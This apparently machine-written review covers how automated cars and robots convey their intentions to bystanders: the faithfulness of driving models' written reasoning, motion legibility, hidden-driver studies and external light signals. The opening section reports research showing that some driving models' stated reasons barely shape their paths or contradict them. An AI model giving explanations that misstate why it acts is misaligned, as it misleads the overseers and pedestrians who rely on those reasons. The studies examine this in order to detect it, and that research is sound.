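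effect of the meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

For Alpamayo 1.5, the newer version, changing the decision in the stated reason moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. This was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 3.28 metres. AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to whether any text was present. Deleting their reasoning or replacing it with filler had, on average, 15.7 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had 3.3 per cent.

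In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object cited in a model's reasoning, then ran three of the models afresh on the edited images. The new reasoning consistently left out the missing object, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

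The researchers also checked whether each path ended on the side named in the model's own reasoning. It did in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA, but in only 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance.

This last measure may overcount Alpamayo's contradictions. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started, which would count as a contradiction. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, therefore designed an automatic checker that compares the path with the lane. They also labelled 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, with better but still not good results. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 came with a matching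 path, so about half of the 150 pairs had both a reliable reason and a matching path.

Reasons for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for yielding, which includes giving way to pedestrians, were reliable in only three of eight. Eight cases are too few for a firm estimate.

AutoVLA's results show why agreement between text and movement is not enough to establish that the text gives the true reason. The model's path nearly always matches the direction described in its text, yet changing the text's meaning barely changes the path. Most likely, both come from the same images and driving instructions, and the text has little influence on the path. A sign based on that text would usually be right about where the car was going but could be wrong about why. Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally, showing that a faithful model will always pass a consistency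 check, but that a model can also pass while choosing its path without using its reasoning.

Other evidence is more favourable to Alpamayo. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in a driving simulator by interfering with their reasoning. As Yu, Feng and Elbaum summarise the results, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's is a by-product. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo and probably weakened its vision, so *VLADriveBench* treats the measured effects as upper limits. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensors and found that its path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when its explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. This correlation does not show that the explanation shaped the path, because a severe disturbance could affect each separately.

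These findings are compatible if Alpamayo 1.5's path depends partly on its reasoning and partly on the images and the car's past movement. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical AI, points out that a changed answer does not by itself prove the original explanation faithful. Similarly, an edited sentence might change a car's path even if the original sentence had played no part in choosing it.

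On this evidence, a company should not display such a model's sentences on the outside of a car as the reason for the car's behaviour. It has better grounds for displaying a reason taken from a planner's record and confirmed by checking that the decision changes when the named cause is removed. If no such reason is available, the car can display only its action, which the software can read from the planned path even when the reason for that path is unknown.

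### Cutting the reason down to one icon

A faithful reason is usually too long for a bystander to read in three seconds. In the three-path example, the full reason is that a particular pedestrian led the system to rate stopping slightly better than slowing and much better than proceeding, and that without the pedestrian the car would have gone on. The van made only a small difference. A designer might reduce this to a lit outline of a walking figure.

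The most serious omission from the icon is which pedestrian the car has responded to. Someone else standing a few metres away could think the icon refers to them and step out, although the software may not have detected them. They might also read a walking figure as an instruction to cross, because that is what it means on traffic lights.

The icon also leaves out the condition for moving off. If two pedestrians are crossing and one reaches the pavement, onlookers may expect the car to go while it is still waiting for the other. The icon doesn't show that the margin between stopping and slowing was narrow, or how certain the software was, though passers-by could do little with either.

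The display could have shown any of the eleven reasons for greeting person C. "The robot was not busy" would have been as true as "C was facing the robot", but only the second would help a person in the hallway understand why the robot had picked C. A designer therefore needs to choose a cause that passes the removal test and answers the question that people nearby are most likely to have.

### From engineers to people in an entrance hall

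Most of these methods were developed for engineers, and none of the driving studies above tested its explanations on pedestrians. Passengers could read a reason on a screen during a ride, but that would not show whether it works for someone at the kerb.

| Source of the reason | Main audience | Tried on bystanders in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's record (Gao and colleagues) | Engineers training driving models | No |
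| Heat maps and attention (Song and colleagues) | Engineers and researchers | No |
| Written reasoning (*Alpamayo-R1*) | Engineers, possibly passengers | No |
| Check of reason against path (Yu, Feng and Elbaum) | Engineers monitoring a car | No |
| Stored decision factors (Stange and Kopp) | Users of a social robot | No |
| Causal model (Love and colleagues) | People whom a robot approaches | Partly |

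The partial exception is a later experiment in *What Would I Do If...?*, in which Love, Andriella and Alenyà put their causal model on a real robot. The robot stood unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, waving at and greeting people. Anyone who walked up could take a short test on its tablet. Of the 115 people who did, the researchers excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, leaving 92.

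The tablet showed each participant a picture of the robot's latest decision and one of three types of text, assigned at random. A control group of 30 read only what the robot had done, for example that it had tried to get person A to talk to it. A group of 31 also read a reason, such as that person A was looking at the robot. Another 31 read the reason plus a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried person B if person A had not been looking. The software generated every explanation on the spot from the robot's actual decision, and chose one at random when several reasons were valid.

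Participants then predicted what the robot would do in a similar scene with an extra person called Bob. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

| Text on the tablet | People | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

People who read a reason predicted the robot's behaviour better than the control group, but adding the counterfactual removed this advantage. Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in. It may also have given readers a false impression of the robot's goal, for example that it preferred to talk to person B and was settling for A. The study did not measure mental effort or confusion, so it could not establish which of these accounts was right.

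In their statistical model, the advantage of a plain reason over both other groups was significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The gaps are 0.17 and 0.20 points, and the reported spread of scores implies a standard error of about 0.23 for each. Each person also answered only one question. The result justifies testing short explanations against longer ones, but it is too weak to rule out counterfactuals.

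The software should still calculate counterfactuals, because a counterfactual search produced the plain reason in this study, just as it identified the pedestrian in the three-path example. Having to read the hypothetical case as well may have burdened people.

The participants also differed from ordinary bystanders. They were probably mostly science and engineering students, and they had chosen to walk up to the robot and read its tablet. People hurrying past a delivery robot would have less time and interest, so even the one-sentence reason might be too long for them.

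## Making movement show intent

Every moving machine gives people nearby some evidence of where it is going, and they need no training to use it. A planner that optimizes only for safety and efficiency does not control how clear that evidence is. Roboticists can measure this clarity, so a planner can also favor paths that onlookers will understand sooner.

### Inferring a goal from part of a path

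The standard account, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), defines legibility and predictability separately in mathematical terms and shows that they can conflict. It starts from the principle of rational action, the idea in psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Someone who sees a robot partway along a path can therefore infer its likely destination by favouring whichever one would make that path efficient.

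Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express this as a probability for each possible goal. With the terms rearranged slightly, the formula is:

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−detour) ÷ Z

detour = C + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)

- S is the starting point and Q is the robot's present position.
- G is one of the possible goals.
- C is the cost of the path the robot has taken from S to Q.
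- V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the same from the start.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the robot moved.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(−1) is about 0.37.
- Z is the sum of P(G) × exp(−detour) over all the goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The detour is measured in whatever the observer expects the robot to save, such as distance or effort. It is the extra amount the robot uses by reaching G through Q instead of taking the best route from the start. Each additional unit of detour cuts a goal's weight to about 37 per cent of what it was.

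Legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(A | path up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here A is the robot's actual goal, t is the time since it set off, and both integrals run from 0 to T, the duration of the movement. The weight f(t) can be T − t, which is highest at the start and falls to zero on arrival. Predictability equals exp(−cost), where cost is the cost of the complete path, so the lowest-cost path is always the most predictable.

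### A robot and two doors

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) in a hall with one door at (−3, 4) and another at (3, 4), in metres. Both doors are 5 metres away, and an onlooker considers them equally likely destinations. The penalty for a path equals its length. The robot is going to the left-hand door and could take any of three paths.

| Path | Detour for left door after 2.3 m | Detour for right door after 2.3 m | Probability of left door after 1 m | Probability of left door after 2.3 m | Total length |
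|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead for 2.3 m, then left | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.75 m |
| Direct line | 0 m | 2.18 m | 0.69 | 0.90 | 5.00 m |
| Exaggerated to the left, through (−2.0, 1.14) | 0.33 m | 3.06 m | 0.75 | 0.94 | 5.33 m |

Going straight ahead is an equally poor route to either door, so the onlooker learns nothing from it. The direct line is a perfect route to the left door and a bad one to the right door. The exaggerated path is slightly inefficient for the left door but would be very inefficient for the right one, so it is clearer than the direct line. If the robot moves at a constant speed, the three paths have legibility scores of about 0.61, 0.77 and 0.82.

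Most of the improvement comes from turning early, which also shortens the trip. Exaggeration adds much less. On the exaggerated path, the probability that the robot is heading for the left door reaches 90 per cent about 0.43 metres sooner than on the direct line. At a walking speed of 1.3 metres a second, this gives the onlooker an extra third of a second but delays the robot's arrival by a quarter of a second.

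These figures depend on how much weight people give each metre of detour, which nobody has measured for a hall like this one. If people gave each metre twice the weight, the direct line would give 0.99 and the robot would have no reason to exaggerate. In a hall half the size, the direct line would give only 0.75 at the corresponding point, because a wrong guess would imply a shorter detour. A robot therefore needs to exaggerate most in small or crowded spaces, where it has the least room to do so.

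### How far a robot can exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm moving towards one of two objects that stood close together. The movement was either direct or curved away from the other object. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for an early correct answer. Scores averaged 6.75 for the curved movements and 5.73 for the direct ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

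Other participants rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined. As the model predicts, they found the direct movement more expected for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The model assumes that people expect efficiency, but for its predictions to hold, they also need to agree on what is efficient for the particular robot, and people unfamiliar with the robot have little information to judge that.

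The formula also has no built-in limit, so in a scene with two goals it can keep rewarding paths that swing farther away from the wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the total cost of the path and tried seven caps with the dot, using answers from 297 people. Scores rose up to the fourth cap and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal than those who saw the moderate one. The formula cannot produce "neither" as an answer because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

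In some layouts, a robot cannot make its goal clearer by curving its path. If it is heading for the middle of three doors in a row, any curve points towards one of the other doors, so the direct line is the clearest path. Optimising for legibility can also bring the robot closer to an obstacle than people would expect.

The formula has no term for where the observer is standing, which also matters. In the two-door hall, the first leg of the exaggerated path points at a spot about 4 metres to the left of the door. Someone standing there would see the robot come straight at them for 2.3 metres before it turned away, so the path that is clearest from the starting point would alarm them. In a busy hall, a modest early turn is safer than a wide curve because it is less likely to mislead someone watching from another angle.

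### What a car can show with its speed and position

A car has to stay in its lane, so it can rarely show its goal by curving its path. But a pedestrian at the kerb is trying to tell whether the car will stop or drive on, and the same reasoning applies if these are treated as the car's possible goals. Firm braking well before a crossing is strong evidence that the car will stop, because it would waste time if the car were going to drive on. Gentle slowing is less clear because a car might do it in either case.

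The table shows what a pedestrian could observe after two seconds if a car is 40 metres from the crossing and moving at 50 km/h. It assumes constant braking once the brakes are on.

| Braking | Speed after 2 seconds | Distance from crossing after 2 seconds | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 12.2 m | Does not stop |
| Late, over the last 20 m | 40 km/h | 13.0 m | 4.3 s |
| Even, over all 40 m | 33 km/h | 17.0 m | 5.8 s |
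| Early and firmer, stopping 10 m short | 27 km/h | 18.7 m | 4.3 s |

The late-braking car is only 0.8 metres behind a car that isn't stopping. The car that stops short is more than 6 metres behind that same car and moving at little more than half its original speed. Both braking cars stop after 4.3 seconds, so braking late saves the passengers no time before the stop and makes it harsher. But the car that stops short still has another 10 metres to drive to the crossing, and people may think it has stopped for something else.

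Creeping forward has the opposite effect to braking. A car that edges towards the crossing while someone is on it seems about to go, even if the software is only adjusting its position. Lateral position is less useful for judging whether a car will stop, but it can help people predict where the car is going. Drifting towards the kerb suggests parking or a turn, while moving out early suggests that the car will pass a parked van instead of waiting behind it.

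### Cars with a hidden driver

To see how pedestrians manage with only a car's movement to guide them, researchers needed cars that appeared to have no driver. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) built a costume from wire mesh, papier-mâché and a real seat cover that made the driver look like an empty seat. The driver looked out through black see-through fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. A dummy laser scanner on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" helped make the car look self-driving.

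They filmed 67 people meeting the car on the Stanford campus, 49 at a car park exit where pedestrians had priority and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed normally, and only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it.

On the second day, the driver approached faster, braked later and sometimes started again briefly after a full stop. People hesitated, slowed down and looked for a driver. One pedestrian recalled that "while I was trying to cross it intended to start, so I stopped". Because the driver changed all three behaviours on the same day, the study cannot separate their effects, but the interviews and video suggest that people lost track of what the car was doing when it restarted.

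The method also works outside California. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) used a hidden driver with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians there changed their behaviour too. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. Some of the extra looking may be curiosity, which will fade as such cars become common.

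*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study on a university campus in Nottingham. A hidden driver took a Nissan Leaf around a route with three zebra crossings and one informal crossing point, and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. A researcher sat visibly in the back like a robotaxi passenger. The car carried one of three experimental displays or none. Of the 520 pedestrians in the coded video, only four crossed behind the car, and in every condition more than 80 per cent kept up their pace.

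Large and colleagues also asked people what information had mattered most when they were deciding whether to cross.

| Most important information | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 25 | 40.3% |
| Distance from the crossing | 18 | 29.0% |
| Display | 10 | 16.1% |
| Position in the road | 7 | 11.3% |
| Behaviour of other people | 2 | 3.2% |

Speed, distance and position account for 50 of the 62 answers. The survey had only 64 respondents, most of them aged 18 to 24, and they chose to take part. People also can't always say what guided a decision they made in a second or two. But the video supports their answers, since people crossed in much the same way whether or not the car had a display. These results don't show whether movement alone is enough in harder situations.

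A person was driving in all these studies. They show that pedestrians can do without a visible driver when a car moves as a careful human would move it. Software may brake for a shadow or hesitate over a gap that a human driver would take, and the studies leave open whether people can read such movements. In Nottingham the car always gave way, so pedestrians never had to recognise when a car was not going to give way.

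### The halting problem

A machine that stops can cause more confusion than one that keeps going. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem", unrelated to the one in computer science, in which people cannot tell whether a stopped machine is yielding or stuck. The name comes from social media videos of self-driving cars, where this confusion can end in a standoff, with each side stopping for the other.

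The same thing happened with a cleaning robot at the airport where Brown and colleagues filmed. A couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall when the robot stopped directly in their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. The people stopped too. When the robot hadn't moved for a few seconds, the couple went round one side and the mother and child round the other. The robot then set off again, into the new path of the mother and child. The mother pulled her child almost into a run to get past, and the robot turned slightly towards them as they went.

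The legibility formula helps explain the standoff. The probabilities of a robot's possible destinations depend on its position, so they do not change while it stands still. A stationary robot that is yielding therefore looks identical to one that is lost. People can tell them apart only by what happened just before the stop and what happens when someone else moves.

Pedestrians normally settle these cases by adjusting to each other. Someone who steps to one side avoids a collision and shows the other person which side is free. The robot gave the passengers no such signal, and then moved as if they had not adjusted to it. In video of a fleet of delivery robots in an office building, Abe and Colombino (2024) similarly found very little mutual engagement in chance encounters. People did sometimes seem to treat the robots as social beings.

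A wavering movement can be as confusing as a stop. In another of the airport recordings, three people were queuing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and second. They moved apart to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled, and the second person stepped back farther to make more room. The robot then turned its steering wheel fully right and fully left before going around the whole queue, which forced the third person to move as well. Each wiggle suggested a different path, and the people in the queue made room for one the robot didn't take.

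Brown and colleagues selected 40 episodes from their six hours of video and transcribed 22 shorter clips. They chose ones that illustrated a problem clearly, so they cannot say how often such trouble occurs. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. Still, the recordings show the sequence of moves that produces a standoff, which suggests a remedy. A robot that yields should stop early and to one side, then stay there until the people have gone past. If it is not yielding, it should keep moving at a steady pace whenever that is safe.

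Evidence from narrow spaces also favours pulling over. In *Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou (2025) asked people how a robot should correct itself after behaving inappropriately in a confined space. They strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. Moving aside solves part of the problem with halting because it clears the path, so people can walk on without working out why the robot stopped.

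### What warehouse workers asked for

In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report five small studies from Amazon warehouses, where robots carry goods through aisles that people also use. They conclude that movement was the robots' most important feature for the workers. In one study, 16 workers walked behind and towards a robot while describing what they noticed. The researchers mainly asked about its lights. Excluding comments about the lights, the workers mentioned its movement twice as often as safety and four times as often as any other feature.

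The workers mainly wanted consistent movement, with straight paths, few jerks and no sudden reversing. In the focus groups, 24 workers wanted the robots to stay 3 to 4.5 metres away and to slow down near people. In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters, playing both robots and humans. They recommended that robots keep off-centre in an aisle to make it obvious which side to pass on, and slow down or stop at blind corners.

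Nobody suggested exaggerated movement. When the people playing robots met someone head-on, they imitated a car's indicators or waved towards the side they were going to take. Exaggeration might still help, because people may not think to ask for a movement that would benefit them, and Fraune and Knepper recommend testing it. But the lack of such suggestions fits the distinction between legibility and predictability. Warehouse workers know the layout, receive training and meet the same machines every day, so they can learn what a robot normally does and want it to keep doing that. A traveller in an airport hasn't learned how the robot normally moves, and gains more from seeing it turn early.

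One of the researchers also worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present, and saw how much people infer from context. Workers were trained to use voice and hand signals at intersections but rarely did. They knew that full pallet jacks usually go to the loading doors and empty ones to the centre of the building. In the formula, this knowledge belongs in P(G), the probability of each goal before anything moves. Bystanders can make similar inferences if a robot's load or markings make its job obvious, and they then need less information from its path.

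Workers sometimes read too much into movement. When a robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one worker took it as a sign of good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." The stop did not show whether the robot could detect people. A pedestrian could make the same mistake when a car happens to brake as they reach the kerb, and step out in front of it when it has not detected them.

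## Deciding whether to add a signal to the movement

Pedestrians learn most of what they need to know from a car's speed and position, but a car that creeps forward or stops for no visible reason can still leave them unsure. An external interface might resolve that uncertainty, but it also gives people one more thing to look at, and it can be wrong. Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

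In *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* (2022), Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou of Delft University of Technology collected three arguments against these devices and five in favour, and left the question open. Many of the arguments are replies to one another, so they are easier to consider in pairs.

### Whether losing the driver leaves a gap

The main argument against signals has three steps:

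- Pedestrians today rarely rely on gestures or eye contact, and darkness, glare or sunglasses often hide the driver's eyes anyway.
- People cross in front of apparently driverless cars much as they cross in front of others.
- Removing the driver therefore takes away very little, and a substitute would have nothing to replace.

The first step understates how often people look at drivers. In an eye-tracking experiment that de Winter and Dodou cite, 36 people walking through a parking garage often glanced at drivers. Observers in another car park saw pedestrians look at the driver in 65 per cent of encounters. Drivers tended to stop or drive on when the pedestrian had looked at them, and were more likely to slow without stopping otherwise. The researchers concluded that a look prompts the driver to decide, though pedestrians may also look more when a driver is already clearly stopping or driving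 on. Car parks also have few rules, so pedestrians have more reason to look at drivers there than at a marked crossing.

An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues separately varied whether the driver made eye contact and whether the car yielded. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact had no effect while the car was far away, and it did not make people want to cross in front of a car that was driving off. But it had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting. Pedestrians therefore do lose a cue when a car has no driver, but mainly in the last seconds of its approach and while it stands still.

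Another problem with the argument is that a signal can do more than replace something. A human driver's plans are private and vague, but an automated car has already calculated its path and could display that it will stop before it begins to brake. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance" and cite a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, in which 28 people held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The yielding cars began to brake 35 metres away, and their displays changed to show this at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe earlier with a display than without one, and the benefit was greatest when it changed at 50 metres. At 50 km/h, a car takes 1.1 seconds to cover the 15 metres between that change and the start of braking.

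A signal is most useful during that extra second, before the car starts to slow. But a false signal would also be hardest to detect then, because a pedestrian can't yet check the display against the car's movement.

### Limited attention and conflicting designs

Streets are already full of things to look at. In one trial on busy city streets, pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip on the car, and in another they looked at the car no more often when it had a signal. Critics also warn that signals will distract people. A light can't distract people if nobody notices it, although a street full of such lights might.

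Supporters reply that people learn what an unfamiliar signal means after a few encounters. De Winter and Dodou accept this but ask whether people still apply what they learned under time pressure, when they may rely on what seems intuitive instead or miss the signal.

Designers have not agreed on what a signal should look like. One survey had counted 70 concepts by mid-2019. Cyan is a popular colour because it is neither red nor green, but people confuse some shades of it with green. Most experiments have involved one pedestrian and one car, so it is unclear how several signalling cars would affect a person's judgement. De Winter and Dodou think it is possible that nobody will ever solve these problems and that the right answer is no signal at all.

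Supporters of adding a lamp point out that movements outside ordinary driving have no agreed meaning. In one study, 1,104 people watched animations of a car that moved sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian did make people expect a stop, but the effect was small and few understood the movement as a message. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error. People would have to learn what such a movement means, just as they would with a lamp. That is a good reason to avoid inventing new movements, but it does little to show that a car that brakes early and steadily also needs a lamp.

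### What movement gets wrong and what it cannot show

People also misread ordinary movement, sometimes with serious results. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections, 20 involving pedestrians and 36 cyclists. In 36 of the 56, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them.

It is less clear that a signal would have prevented these crashes. Drivers and automated cars cannot signal to a cyclist they have not detected. Better detection would help more in such cases, as de Winter and Dodou recognise. A signal could still help by showing a planned turn early. The absence of a signal might also warn people, but only if they had come to expect one from every car that yields.

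Movement never shows some facts, such as whether the automated system is in control or whether it has detected a pedestrian. In a virtual-reality experiment by Epke and colleagues, participants gestured to a car that they wanted to cross, and some cars displayed "I SEE YOU" in reply. Participants who got the reply stopped gesturing sooner. Designers have also proposed that a parked car could warn a pedestrian about a vehicle hidden behind it. The objection that movement already communicates enough doesn't apply to these uses, but each of them needs its own evidence.

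The remaining argument for adding a signal is that people want one. In the experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, 23 of the 28 participants ranked the car without a display last. At an airport, 102 vehicles carried a front brake light for three and a half months. Researchers questioned 197 staff, who reported good experiences with the light more often than bad ones (3.35 against 1.99 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, very often). After meeting an automated shuttle with a display, 17 of 30 people called such communication necessary, and 16 said it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. Most participants in the city trial liked the idea of a light strip even though they had not noticed the one on the car. Such approval matters for public acceptance, but it is poor evidence that a signal helps people cross.

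### Varying the braking and the signal together

To find out what a signal adds, researchers have to vary it separately from the car's movement. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) did this in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, using a real car with a light band. The band was off, steadily lit to show that the car was in automated mode, or animated to show that it was yielding. According to *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the car braked in three different ways, always stopping 5 metres from the participant.

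| Braking | Distance from participant at start | Distance covered while braking | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45 m | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| Early and hard, then a slow roll | 45 m | 16 m | 5.17 m/s² |
| Late and hard | 24 m | 19 m | 5.17 m/s² |

These figures imply a starting speed of about 50 km/h. They also imply that the car in the second row had slowed to roughly 19 km/h while still 29 metres away, and then kept rolling towards the participant.

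Dey and colleagues found that the yielding signal helped most when the car was moving too slowly to be an obvious threat but fast enough that people were unsure whether it would stop, as in the slow roll. People were more willing to cross when the signal accompanied gentle or early braking than when the car braked late and hard. But participants only reported their willingness and did not step into the road.

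Lau and colleagues had people cross in front of a car with a hidden driver. The car yielded early or late, with its light band off, steady or pulsing to show that it was giving way. People set off earlier when the band was pulsing than when it was steady or off. They also felt safer and trusted the car more when it pulsed and yielded early than when it pulsed and yielded late, so the pulsing signal did not make up for late braking.

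In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern using video. While watching a car approach, 23 people swiped up or down on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross. Harsh braking made them less willing. A text display partly offset this effect and made the most difference when the car's intent was ambiguous.

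Other experiments also found that signals speed people up, but their results on braking are less clear. *Automated vehicles in urban traffic*, a virtual-reality study of six ways of approaching a pedestrian, found that a yielding signal clearly cut the time people took to start crossing, while the distance at which the car began to brake had mixed effects. One reason may be that early braking gives people longer to make sure of what the car will do. Lau and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which people preferred the car to start braking 25 metres away rather than 16, yet took longer to recognise what it was going to do when it braked earlier.

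Faster crossing is an improvement only if pedestrians still wait for cars that don't yield. *How Do eHMIs Affect Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior?* tested this with 24 people who walked through a virtual street in motion-tracking suits. They walked faster when a yielding car had a display than when it did not, and they did not cross in front of cars that kept going.

### A crossing test with a real car

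*Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew, Graefe and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the few crossing tests run outside a laboratory or test track. Thirty people, mostly students, walked a set route on the grounds of the Technical University of Munich after being told that the study was about GPS tracking. Along the way, they repeatedly met a BMW i3s whose driver and co-driver were hidden under seat covers.

The car approached at 20 km/h, began to brake 7 metres from the participant and stopped 4 metres away. The co-driver switched on the signal by hand as the braking began. Each participant encountered the car 12 times, three times with each display and three times with none. The researchers measured the time from the start of braking until the participant stepped off to cross.

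| Display | Intended message | Mean time to start | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.30 s | 1.13 s |
| Pulsing light band | "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.41 s | 0.82 s |
| Lit segment that follows the person | "I saw you" | 1.71 s | 1.17 s |
| Pulsing band and a lamp aimed at the person | Both messages | 1.54 s | 0.95 s |

With the pulsing band alone, people started 0.89 seconds sooner than with no display (p = 0.002). The band combined with the lamp also made a significant difference (p = 0.031), but the segment that only showed detection did not. The choice of display had a large effect by the usual conventions (partial eta squared = 0.23), accounting for 23 per cent of the variation in starting times after excluding stable differences between people and the effects of other differences between conditions.

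If the reported distances are exact, the car took only about 1.1 seconds to stop, so the average participant set off after it had stopped, whichever display it had. The band seems mainly to have shortened the time participants waited in front of the stopped car. Onkhar and colleagues found that a driver's eye contact also matters most when the car is stationary.

The evidence is weaker than the effect size suggests. The researchers had to discard the data from one of their two crossing points, and their reported statistics imply that the main analysis covered 23 people. The car also stopped every time, so participants could learn to cross without looking at the band. When asked why they had felt well informed about what the car would do next, 16 people mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the signal. Only 13 had noticed the aimed lamp, and three participants thought it was a camera.

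In a comparable test with a real car, which Lau and colleagues attribute to Faas and colleagues, a signal made people feel safer but did not significantly change when they started to cross. The car in that test slowed from 30 km/h over 18 metres, whereas the car in Munich braked over only 3 metres. A signal may save time mainly when people have little braking to watch, which would explain both results and fits the finding about ambiguous movement. The two tests differed in other ways too, so checking this would require varying the braking distance within a single experiment.

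### When the signal and the movement disagree

In the experiment by Dey and colleagues, participants went by the car's movement when the light band contradicted it. But in a virtual-reality test described by De Winter and Dodou, many people stepped into the road because a light strip signalled a stop, although the car never slowed. This was their 19th encounter, and the earlier ones had taught them what the light meant. Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey (2024) report in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users* that an online study also found that signals can do harm when they do not match the movement. People can recover from a false signal only if they are still watching the car and have time to react.

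An accurate signal can still mislead people. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* compared a signal for the car's state with one for its intent to yield. Both helped people recognise a yielding car, and when neither came on, people noticed that the car was not yielding. But when the car slowed with the state signal lit, participants repeatedly thought it was yielding to them when it was not. They rated the two signals equally good to use, so a team that relied on ratings would have missed this difference.

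### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues conducted the widest survey of the debate. In July 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,400 records. Removing duplicates left 1,961, and screening left 512. They added another 108 from the reference lists of existing reviews. Of the resulting 620 publications, 563 dealt mainly with external interfaces and 57 mentioned them in passing.

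One researcher coded every publication by hand, using a document-analysis program only to flag possible mistakes. The researcher recorded the road users, the vehicles and the type of work, which could be early design research, tests of particular devices and situations, or attempts to consolidate the field. The coding of road users and vehicles relied on titles and abstracts, so the counts may miss some details.

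Much of the evidence concerns pedestrians and passenger cars. Pedestrians appear in 424 publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51, even though cyclists made up most of the victims in the crash analysis above. Passenger cars appear in 407, while all freight vehicles together, including delivery robots, appear in 28. Only 10 publications examine real deployments or tests on public roads.

Tran and colleagues decided against combining the experiments into one overall estimate of how much signals help. Studies used the same name for different measurements, the settings ranged from virtual reality to public roads, and many reports left out effect sizes or gave only qualitative results, so an average would have been misleading. Nobody can therefore give a general figure for the benefit of a signal, and the 0.89 seconds from Munich applies only to that car, place and way of braking.

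A comparison of 55 earlier reviews found that they broadly agree that people need some form of interaction with automated vehicles, that movement is highly effective but cannot resolve every ambiguity, and that any added message should be simple and preferably a description rather than an instruction. The reviews disagree about whether a separate device is necessary and which kind works best. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 55 independent findings would be, because reviews of one field draw on many of the same experiments.

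The survey also finds that most research ideas do not reach use. Car makers' concepts have included projected crosswalks, smiling fronts and headlamps that look like eyes, but the cars and robots on the street mostly have light bars, simple displays and basic sounds. Tran and colleagues found no widely deployed external interface on Baidu Apollo's and Pony.ai's cars in China, which communicate mainly through movement. Regulation narrows the options further, mainly to the colour and placement of lamps and to indicators that automation is on.

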